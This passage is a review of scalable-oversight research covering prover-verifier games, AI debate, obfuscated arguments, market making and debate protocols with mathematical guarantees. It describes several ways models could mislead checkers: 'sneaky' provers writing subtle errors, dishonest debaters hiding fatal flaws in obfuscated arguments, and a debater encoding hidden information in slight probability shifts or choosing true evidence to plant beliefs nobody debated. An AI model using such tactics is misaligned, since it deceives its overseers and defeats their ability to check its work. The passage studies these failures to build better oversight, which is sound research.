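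The experiment tested a simple form of help, using a model from 2023 and questions far outside the participants' expertise. Experts, or people given better critiques, might do much better. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any form of help with how well people do when they see only the model's answer. Accepting that answer every time is another sensible baseline.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

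Developers can also train the model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a GPT-4-family model without this aim, rewarding it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

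The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. The "helpful" prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover should write wrong ones that it accepts. Each round of training has two steps:

1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions from the original model and from provers of earlier rounds.
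2. The prover trains against the new verifier in both roles.

For example, suppose the verifier scores a solution 0.8 points above the average for its group. In the helpful role, the prover receives 0.8 if the solution is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. The sneaky role reverses these signs. Any solution with a below-average score receives −1, so the prover has to convince the verifier in either role.

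A perfect outcome would be complete, meaning that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. It would also be sound, meaning that no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted, so the false positive rate is zero. Kirchner and colleagues could only approximate these properties, but over several rounds the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people could check its solutions about as well as those of the original model.

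Training a model to give checkable answers improved its accuracy less than training it for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the method achieved half the improvement. If correctness training raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, for example, this method would raise it to 75%.

Separating solving from explaining may avoid this loss. Kirchner and colleagues, whose prover did both in the same text, suggested the separation, and Kim and Lee (2026) tried it in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver for correctness, then leave it unchanged and train a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. The rewritten solution doesn't have to show how the solver found the answer, as long as a reader can verify that the answer is right.

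The results also depended on the verifier's size. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation, but became unstable when it had used a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poor training settings might also explain the failures at both extremes.

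The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, so the training also produces a model that is good at writing subtle mistakes. People caught fewer of its errors in later rounds, although this comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to create flawed answers for training critics, which contractors did by hand for CriticGPT.

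The game still requires known answers during training, both to teach the verifier and to reward the prover. For problems without known answers, developers would have to hope that a model trained this way would still write checkable solutions. Kirchner and colleagues could not test this because they used only one set of school mathematics problems.

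## Debate between two systems, and false arguments that cannot be refuted

Prover-verifier games need known answers during training. Debate needs only a judge's verdict, and relies on a second system to expose the mistakes that the judge would miss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

1. Two debaters, usually copies of one model, see a question and each give an answer.
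2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both profit from the same falsehood.

The judge might be asked to choose whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. A debater can also argue that the question can't be settled in the time available, and should win if that argument succeeds. After training, developers can use a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

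In one of the paper's examples, a woman asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the woman's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. To extend the example, suppose Alice replies that the holiday starts in ten days. The woman checks her calendar, sees that it starts in three weeks, and declares Bob the winner.

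The debaters never discussed beaches, prices or the weather in February. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she should have used it, so her choice is evidence that none of the objections she left out was better. She also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska. With ten sensible replies at each of six turns, there are a million possible debates. The judge reads only one of them and trusts the debaters to have picked the best reply each time.

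### Why honesty might win

Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They illustrate this with a game where two people argue about whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits everything he has said, while Alice only has to describe the picture. Eventually they disagree about one pixel, and Alice reveals it. The researchers found lying extremely difficult in this game, but they played it only informally.

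The mathematical argument replaces the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such an algorithm can solve the problems in the class P. If a single system gives it a proof to check, it can decide the problems in NP, such as whether a number has a factor in some range. If two systems debate, it can decide the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

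The extra power comes from alternating "there is" with "for every". Take the statement:

there is a digit *x* such that for every digit *y* there is a digit *z* with *x* + *y* + *z* = 18.

Alice and Bob debate a statement about the digits 0 to 9: there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* with *x* + *y* + *z* = 18. Alice says it is true and Bob says it is false. Alice chooses the digits that follow "there is", and Bob chooses the one that follows "for every". Alice picks 9 for *x*. Whatever digit Bob picks, she answers with 9 minus that digit, and the judge only has to add three numbers to see that she is right. If the statement required a total of 19, it would be false. Bob would then pick 0, because Alice's two digits can't add up to more than 18.

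Without an opponent, Alice would have to list her reply to each of Bob's ten options. If Bob had ten turns and the formula had no simple pattern, her list would need ten billion entries, but the debate would still consist of about 20 choices and one check. Any problem in PSPACE can be turned into a formula of this kind with polynomially many turns, so the debater who is right always has a winning strategy.

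The judge may not need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. About 23 bits are enough for a calculation that a circuit of a million logic gates could do.

Irving and colleagues also apply the idea to counting. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and if her figures add up to 26, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half she has miscounted, and she has to divide that one too. After at most seven divisions, she is claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime, and the judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13. A range of a billion billion numbers would take about 60 divisions. The same method can check a long simulation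 if no step involves chance. Otherwise, a liar can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is very improbable.

### A test with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few bright pixels of each picture. It recognised the digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% of the time from four.

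In the debate, one program argued for the true digit and another for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier then decided which digit fitted better. The honest program won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The test was fairly demanding because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted a picture as a loss for the honest program if any lie won.

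The result depended on the liar naming its digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most of the successful lies presented another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest program couldn't show a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

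The experiment shows that competing debaters can select better evidence than chance does, but we can infer much less from it about arguments in language. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't misreport it, and nobody had to follow a chain of reasoning. The programs also came close to optimal play, since they could try 10,000 continuations before each move and see how the judge would respond.

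### What has to go right

The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally, that the judge decides the final point correctly, and that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. Irving and colleagues doubted whether training would reliably produce such debaters. For example, two models might both become honest and lose the ability to expose lies for lack of practice, so that the first to start lying again would win.

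People may also be poor judges. They tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, and the final point of a debate may be hard to understand. In the paper's example, the debate is about a proof thousands of pages long, and Alice says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1,729. The debate eventually narrows to one inference about objects the judge has never heard of. He might be able to check its logic without knowing the terms, but if he misjudges it, the wrong side wins the debate.

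*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows that a false answer can win even when the debaters play optimally and the judge is careful. In the paper's model, each debater can reveal only a limited number of facts, all of them true. The judge updates correctly on each fact but doesn't account for the debaters having chosen which ones to reveal. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater can reveal, truth wins, because either debater can reveal them all. If it depends on just one more, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

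Suppose a building has 20 switches, all on, and each debater can reveal ten facts. The question is whether all 20 are on, and the judge thinks any switch he hasn't seen is equally likely to be on or off. The honest debater reveals ten switches, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge puts the chance that the other ten are also on at (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the honest debater loses.

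Debate can also fail on a question such as whether an odd number of switches are on, because a single unseen switch leaves the judge 50% sure of either answer. A judge who expects most switches to be off will be confident after every statement, but each new switch that is on reverses his verdict. A debater can also use up the honest side's turns by raising a plausible problem that takes several statements to explain away.

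Kovařík and Carey propose checking whether the judge's verdict depends on who speaks last. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 80% when the "yes" side speaks last and 30% when it speaks first, at least one of those verdicts is wrong by 25 points or more. But a small difference doesn't show that the debate works. In the example where all 20 switches are on, the judge reaches the same wrong verdict in either order.

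Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Both sides present their strongest points first, so the error depends only on how unevenly the remaining evidence is divided between them.

These debaters can't make general claims, though Kovařík and Carey think such claims may be critical to debate's success. If the honest debater could claim that all 20 switches are on, the opponent would have to name one that was off, and the judge could look at it. General claims would also let the debaters settle the odd-or-even question by dividing the switches into halves, as with the prime numbers. But dividing a claim helps only if the honest debater knows which half is wrong.

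### Debates about physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in 2019. The debates were about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because the floating ice displaces its own weight in water.) One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, before a judge who knew less physics. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer within ten minutes more than 90% of the time.

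Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and moved the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The team therefore introduced rounds in which each debater made a few short claims, the other objected, and the next round dealt with only one objection. The dishonest debaters then used ambiguous phrases and chose their meaning once they saw which part of the argument was under attack.

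Cross-examination addressed that problem. A debater could question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which hadn't seen the later arguments, and show the judge any contradiction. In debates between people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could play the copy. In theory, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to the complexity class NEXP, and it seemed to help in practice too. But the team could not fix another problem.

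### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that nobody can find. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

They give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, pick some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argue for two things:

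- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is wrong. The second is wrong if A is true, and the first is wrong if it isn't, so a debater who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can defend each claim in a similar way, using new statements that are also about 50% likely. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

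Suppose an argument has 1,000 plausible sub-claims, one of which is false. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each sub-claim has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. If the debate follows one sub-claim chosen at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the error. To have a 90% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 900 sub-claims, which is hardly easier than reading the whole argument.

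A judge who refused to trust anything so complicated would reject every true argument of that length too, because a true argument with 1,000 sub-claims looks almost the same as one with a single false sub-claim. In both cases, one side would say every step is sound, the other would say there must be a mistake somewhere, and a random check would almost always find nothing. Suppose half of all such arguments are true. After 100 sub-claims pass inspection, the chance that the argument is true rises only from 50% to about 53%. If the judge accepted every argument that survived one random check, 99.9% of the false ones would get through.

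Very heavy penalties for false sub-claims would solve this if the judge were perfect, since true arguments contain none. But if the judge misjudges 1% of individual sub-claims, a true argument fails a random check 1% of the time and a false one about 1.1% of the time, so the penalty falls almost equally on both. Even a 1% error rate may be too optimistic. One of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments already contained around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The debaters' estimates for the individual claims the judge would have to decide differed by at most about 4 percentage points. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

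They also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is an enormous number known to be the product of smaller ones, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to make progress on factoring the number to say which. A judge could probably learn to distrust this particular argument, because factoring is notoriously hard. The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign.

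An expert might sense that something is wrong with an obfuscated argument but find it hard to justify that feeling to a beginner, because it comes from solving hundreds of problems. Even honest debaters may have to present reasoning quite unlike the reasoning that convinced them, since an expert can often reach an answer quickly using concepts the judge lacks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument that is short for an AI system can become too long to write out once every step is simple enough for a person. The debaters then have to explore it one branch at a time, which can let a hidden error survive.

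This greatly weakens the PSPACE result. The theorem allows debaters unlimited computation, so an honest debater can always find the false sub-claim. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only answers in a smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are answers with a proof short enough to write out in full, which the judge can check using some random choices. Debate could still help people with arguments too long for them to check alone, but not with arguments that are very long compared with the debaters' available computation.

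The evidence comes from a small group of people and a few physics puzzles. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they had been studying, but they give worked examples and don't report how often judges were wrong. They were less sure that the tactic matters in free-form debates, where a liar has easier options. Still, errors that experts can't find are not limited to these experiments, since mathematicians have sometimes believed faulty proofs for years. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial fix, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes as limited to problems that divide into sufficiently stable parts.

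### Market making

Evan Hubinger proposed a variant of debate in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model predicts what a person will finally believe about a question, and a second model shows her whatever argument will move her furthest from that prediction. If the first model predicts that she will be 70% sure of a claim, the second might find an argument that leaves her at 20%. The first model then revises its prediction, and the two models repeat the process until no argument changes the prediction. The settled prediction is the answer, much as a market price settles once traders have nothing new to add.

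The obvious weakness is that people may settle on a falsehood if the arguments for it are more persuasive. The second model must also optimize only for its next argument, because if it planned ahead it could get more reward by releasing information in small pieces. A commenter on the proposal objected that the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments she has read, which limits the method to problems in NP. Hubinger replied that the person could also rely on the first model's predictions about smaller questions, but she would then be trusting answers she can't check. Obfuscated arguments would also be a problem, because once one has convinced her, the second model can't change her mind by pointing out the false step unless it knows where that step is.

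## Debate rules with mathematical guarantees

The PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues replaces the human judge with a short algorithm. Such an algorithm can add three digits but can't determine whether a clause in a contract is fair. Later theorists wanted results for tasks that need human judgement at many points, and rules that prevent a dishonest debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a flaw that neither debater can find.

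### Human judgement as an oracle

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a model that drafts contracts. Every passage matters because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but having an expert read a whole contract for each training reward would be far too expensive. They therefore describe a task as a computation that sometimes consults an oracle, a function that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. The oracle stands for human judgement, and the only way to learn its answer is to ask. The rest of the computation is a list of written instructions, such as "for each clause, ask whether it is fair to both parties".

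The debaters may consult the oracle often, but the judge may do so only rarely. A person has to answer each of the judge's queries, whereas the model answers a debater's query by predicting what a person would say. The number of queries the judge makes therefore determines how much human labour a debate requires.

Suppose that Alice says the answer to some question is yes and Bob disputes it. Theorists want the rules of the debate to have two properties:

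- Completeness: if the answer is yes, an honest Alice probably wins, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, an honest Bob probably wins, whatever Alice does.

A guarantee that the honest side will probably win can be fairly weak. In the main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, that side wins at least 60% of the time. But if the judge holds 101 independent debates on the same question and takes the majority verdict, that verdict is right about 98% of the time.

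Computer scientists already knew how a single untrusted system could prove the answer to any problem in PSPACE to a weak verifier. But those methods use the code of the computation, and nobody has the code for human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that without the code, if a result depends on a thousand human judgements all being right, a single system could misreport any one of them, so the verifier would have to check them all. In a debate, an opponent that finds the false judgement can point it out.

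### Checking only the disputed step

In the simplest form of doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of the computation, including what a person would say wherever the instructions call for human judgement. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs little more computation than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the judge needs much less.

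The main version uses probabilities because people often disagree. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the instructions say to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and reports a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins.

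If Bob accepts the 75%, the debaters still have to settle at those odds whether the study is in or out, without either of them controlling the result. Each picks a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part. For example, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.5, which is below 0.75, so the study is out. The result is random as long as at least one debater picked at random without knowing the other's number. Cross-examination, in which each debater questions a separate copy of the opponent, keeps the numbers secret. The original rules had no such safeguard against a liar who chose the random events.

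Small errors in the reported probabilities can add up. Suppose a plan works only if 1,000 steps all succeed, and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, so the plan works 37% of the time. If Alice reports 99.8% for every step, the plan appears to work only 14% of the time, although each report is off by a tenth of a percentage point. The theorem therefore includes a limit *K* on how sensitive the result is. If no human probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* times that amount. In this example, *K* would have to be at least 230. The number of people the judge must ask grows with *K*², so the method saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 here.

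Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the amount of human judgement as constant when *K* is fixed, meaning that it doesn't grow with the length of the task. But even with *K* = 1, the published rules require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Proofs of this kind usually use larger constants than necessary, so a real debate might need far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

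The more serious restriction is that Alice has to write out an argument that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough patience. This is how the method avoids obfuscated arguments, since Bob can find the false step if every step is written down and he can predict what a person would say about each. In their later work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to making a programmer document how and why every piece of the code works before a reviewer asks about any of it. The method suits a long contract better than it suits reasoning too long to write down, which the original debate proposal was meant to handle.

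### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, returns to splitting a claim into smaller ones and following only one of them. But Bob no longer has to find the mistake. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
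3. Bob estimates the probability of every combination of the sub-claims being true or false. On average, Alice gains if these estimates imply a probability for the whole claim that differs from his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat the process. At the end, a person judges the last claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how that verdict compares with Bob's estimate.

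Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says the whole claim is certainly false and each sub-claim is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with 0% for the whole. Alice picks one and splits it into ten in the same way. Bob now thinks there is a 10% chance that one of these ten is false, so he gives each 99%. After a third split he gives each 99.9%, and a person judges the one Alice picks.

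Alice might bet that 99.9% is too low. She gains 0.001 if the claim is true and loses 0.999 if it is false, so on average she gets

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess which of the 1,000 claims was false. Under the newer rules, he can admit that he doesn't know, and Alice can benefit from his ignorance only if she knows more than he does.

Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all 1,000 claims are true. An honest Alice would then gain 0.001 every time, but training would need about 1,000 debates to detect such a small difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable decomposition. If each sub-claim differs from its true answer with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a limit set in advance. When ten sub-claims must all hold, ρ is 10,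 and 10% doubt about each is enough to make the conclusion look certainly false. When two thirds of a set of studies support a conclusion that needs only a majority, ρ is about 4. Bob would then need 25% doubt about each supporting study, which gives Alice a much larger error to catch. The stakes also grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so her gain from catching him outweighs her earlier losses.

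Under these conditions, an honest Alice who knows the answers to her sub-claims is guaranteed a certain average payoff. If she is right only 80% of the time, some Bob can limit her to about 80% of that payoff. Only the first result requires stability. Instability may make Alice lose with a true argument, but it doesn't help her win with a false one.

The guarantee requires Bob to have more computation than Alice, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q* for *q* sub-claims. With ten sub-claims this factor is about a billion, so Alice would have to split claims into only a few parts at a time. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the right answers, which nobody has during training, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. The main theorem was wrong in an earlier version because of how it defined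 stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version includes their correction.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims, but now she also says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses at once, or pick a sub-claim to pursue.

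In the paper's example, an AI system has done social science research, and Alice defends one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says 66 of them qualify. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Even if Bob has no idea which papers are bad, he can choose one of the 66 statements at random and have about a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. The sensitivity ρ is the inverse of this chance, or about 4.

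A person may not be able to judge a whole paper, so the debate can go further down. Suppose that each paper's standing depends on 99 pieces of evidence in the same way, and each piece of evidence on 99 smaller points. If Alice's original claim is false, Bob reaches a false statement at the third level with a probability of at least

(1/4)³ = 1/64,

and a person who checks it will rule against her. About 190 debates would catch her at least once with a probability of 95%. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 points. So the cost grows with 4³ = 64, and the number of papers hardly matters.

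If Alice says only 50 of the 99 papers qualify, a single false statement would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Over three levels, the work required would grow with 50³ = 125,000. Bob could therefore point out that the argument is more sensitive than the rules allow, and Alice would lose even if all 50 papers do qualify.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends this as a natural restriction, since people should be suspicious of an argument that rests on many imprecise judgements and collapses if any one is wrong. That seems right for a review of the evidence, but a mathematical proof with 99 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 99 and would also fail the restriction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover-estimator paper that debaters could be required to write mathematical claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer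 can check, and to use debate only for evidence that accumulates.

For rules other than a majority, Bob measures sensitivity by giving each sub-claim a weight. If reversing all the answers in a group of sub-claims would overturn the conclusion, the group's weights must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight over all the sub-claims that meets this requirement. In the example, Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, because it takes 17 of them to overturn the majority, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. He then picks a sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing her false statements would overturn it, so Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Bounded sensitivity is equivalent to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires, so both protocols cover the same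 problems.

### Guarantees against every opponent

The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate mainly in its kind of guarantee. The older guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. For every strategy Alice might use to lie, Bob has a strategy that beats it, but he may need a different one each time. If Alice changes her tactics during training, Bob has to adapt before he can beat her again.

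In the new protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob can compute the weights and pick a sub-claim by the same rule whatever strategy Alice uses. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that training is much more stable in such games. This is plausible, but the paper offers no experiment with real debaters.

The older guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. If Alice were right 99% of the time, she could still be wrong on 100 questions out of 10,000, and those might be the ones that matter most. The newer result applies to each question separately. But an honest Alice still has to know the answers to her sub-claims and find a way to split the question that isn't too sensitive. Neither protocol can help her if she has only a hunch.

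### The limit of asking questions

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better while human judgement remains a black box. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and there are *d* levels, any method that gives the right verdict with a probability of 1 − ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε) · ρ^*d*

questions to the oracle. With ρ = 4, three levels and 90% reliability, that is 0.8 × 64, or at least 52 questions. This holds even if the judge has an honest Bob to help and can see the whole argument. The count includes the questions that Bob answers for himself by predicting what people would say.

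For any method that collects too few human answers, the proof identifies a group of answers that the method will probably never collect, but that would change the correct conclusion if they were all reversed. The method will therefore usually give the same verdict whether or not they are reversed, and in one of those cases the verdict must be wrong.

Improving on this limit would require knowing something about how human judgements are related. They do follow patterns in practice. For example, a reader who rejects one study for lacking a control group will probably reject the next one for the same reason. Chen and colleagues analyse an extreme case of structure, in which the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. A single system can then convince the verifier without an opponent, and the verifier needs to query the oracle only once, provided the system has limited computing power. A database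 can be converted into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement can be.

Chen and colleagues also have a method for when a small share of wrong answers from the oracle wouldn't change the result. The verifier can then check a sample of the answers, much as Bob does with the papers. They prefer a single system because debate assumes that the two models are equally able and one is truthful, which may not be realistic. But their method needs the whole computation to be fixed at the start, while in debate Alice can choose how to split a claim as she goes.

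Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. They give a figure of 23 bits for a circuit of a million logic gates. In that debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob points to a faulty one. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and 3 more to check its output against its two inputs. The judge could hardly read fewer. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach only about a million different positions, so an answer that depends on every bit of a million-bit question needs about 20. Choosing bits at random would save at most about three.

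But this count leaves out the debaters' work and assumes they have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always tell which gate is faulty. The lower bound for sensitive arguments counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. The judge needs to look at very little if Bob already knows where the mistake is, but otherwise somebody has to search for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether checks can be this short when debaters have limited computing power, or whether checks in debates between real language models can be nearly as short.

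### When the oracle is wrong

All three protocols treat the human answer as correct by definition. Doubly-efficient debate allows for disagreement among people, so if 75% of them call a study flawed and Alice reports 75%, she has told the truth under the rules. But if the study is fine and most people have misunderstood its method, the rules still reward her for predicting their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

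*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) drops this assumption in a simpler setting, where a fallible person checks a single model's claim. For instance, a conference organiser might check a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts by testing randomly chosen requirements and rejecting the schedule as soon as one check fails. If any bad schedule breaks at least 5% of several thousand requirements, it has at most about a 5% chance of passing 60 checks. But if the organiser misreads one requirement in 100, a good schedule has only a 55% chance of passing. More checks make the organiser more likely to reject both false and true claims. The paper gives conditions under which a person can keep the risks of accepting false claims and rejecting true ones low, although its simulations used a second language model in place of the person.

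The same arithmetic applies to the debate about the 99 papers. If the person at the end never makes a mistake, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss would prove that she lied. With a 1% error rate, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates, so the judge would have to compare loss rates. A liar would lose at least 2.5% of debates and an honest Alice 1%, and telling these apart reliably would take several hundred debates. This assumes that the mistakes are random. If people consistently misjudge some kind of question, a dishonest Bob could steer the debate towards it.

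### Choosing which truths the judge hears

A debate can also reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and Alice can prove it in many ways. If she also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance, she can choose evidence that suggests it. She wins honestly and the verdict is correct, but the judge also comes to believe that poor maintenance is to blame, which nobody debated.

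The rules of doubly-efficient debate have to tolerate small errors in the probabilities that one debater, Alice, reports, because nobody can measure human judgement exactly. Alice can use this tolerance to convey information by shifting each report slightly up or down. If the shifts are small enough, her opponent, Bob, has no grounds for a successful challenge, and her chance of winning barely changes. Over a long debate, the shifts can together reveal a great deal about a question that the judge never asked. Larger shifts reveal more per step but increase her risk of losing the debate.

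Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy: letting Bob also challenge a persistent drift over many steps. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long stretch, while a steady shift doesn't, so checking 100 steps together can expose a shift about a tenth the size of one that checking a single step can expose. In their analysis, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, and an Alice whose shifts are large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work to check the longer stretch, and smaller shifts still get through. Because the test measures the average error, a debater might also escape it by making shifts that cancel out but follow a pattern someone else could read. The remedy also doesn't stop Alice from choosing, among several accurate reasons to call the bridge unsafe, the ones that make the maintenance crew look bad.

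## Experiments on whether debate helps a weaker judge

The theorems about debate assume an honest debater who can find the flaw in the opponent's argument and a judge who decides the last point correctly. Experiments test whether people and language models come close to meeting these assumptions. In the simplest experiments, researchers ask people or existing models to argue, without training them on the judge's verdicts. They then show the exchange to a judge who knows less and count how often the judge picks the right answer.

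Debate helped the judge a lot in some studies, did not help in others and hurt in a few. These mixed results make more sense when the studies are grouped by what the judge lacked.

### Judges who can't see the text

The early experiments gave the debaters a long story and hid most or all of it from the judge. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested one-turn and then two-turn debates on questions from QuALITY, and neither helped people answer. But in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which also used QuALITY and had people as debaters, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy with a single adviser.

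Michael and colleagues had made several changes, any of which might explain the gain. Their debates had no fixed length and averaged 2.7 rounds, judges could question the debaters, and the gap in knowledge between debaters and judge was wider. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the judges' errors in the consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, which may also help explain the gain.

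Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. People who judged these debates answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for people who answered without a debate. Weaker language models also judged better after a debate, and debates helped more when the debaters were more persuasive.

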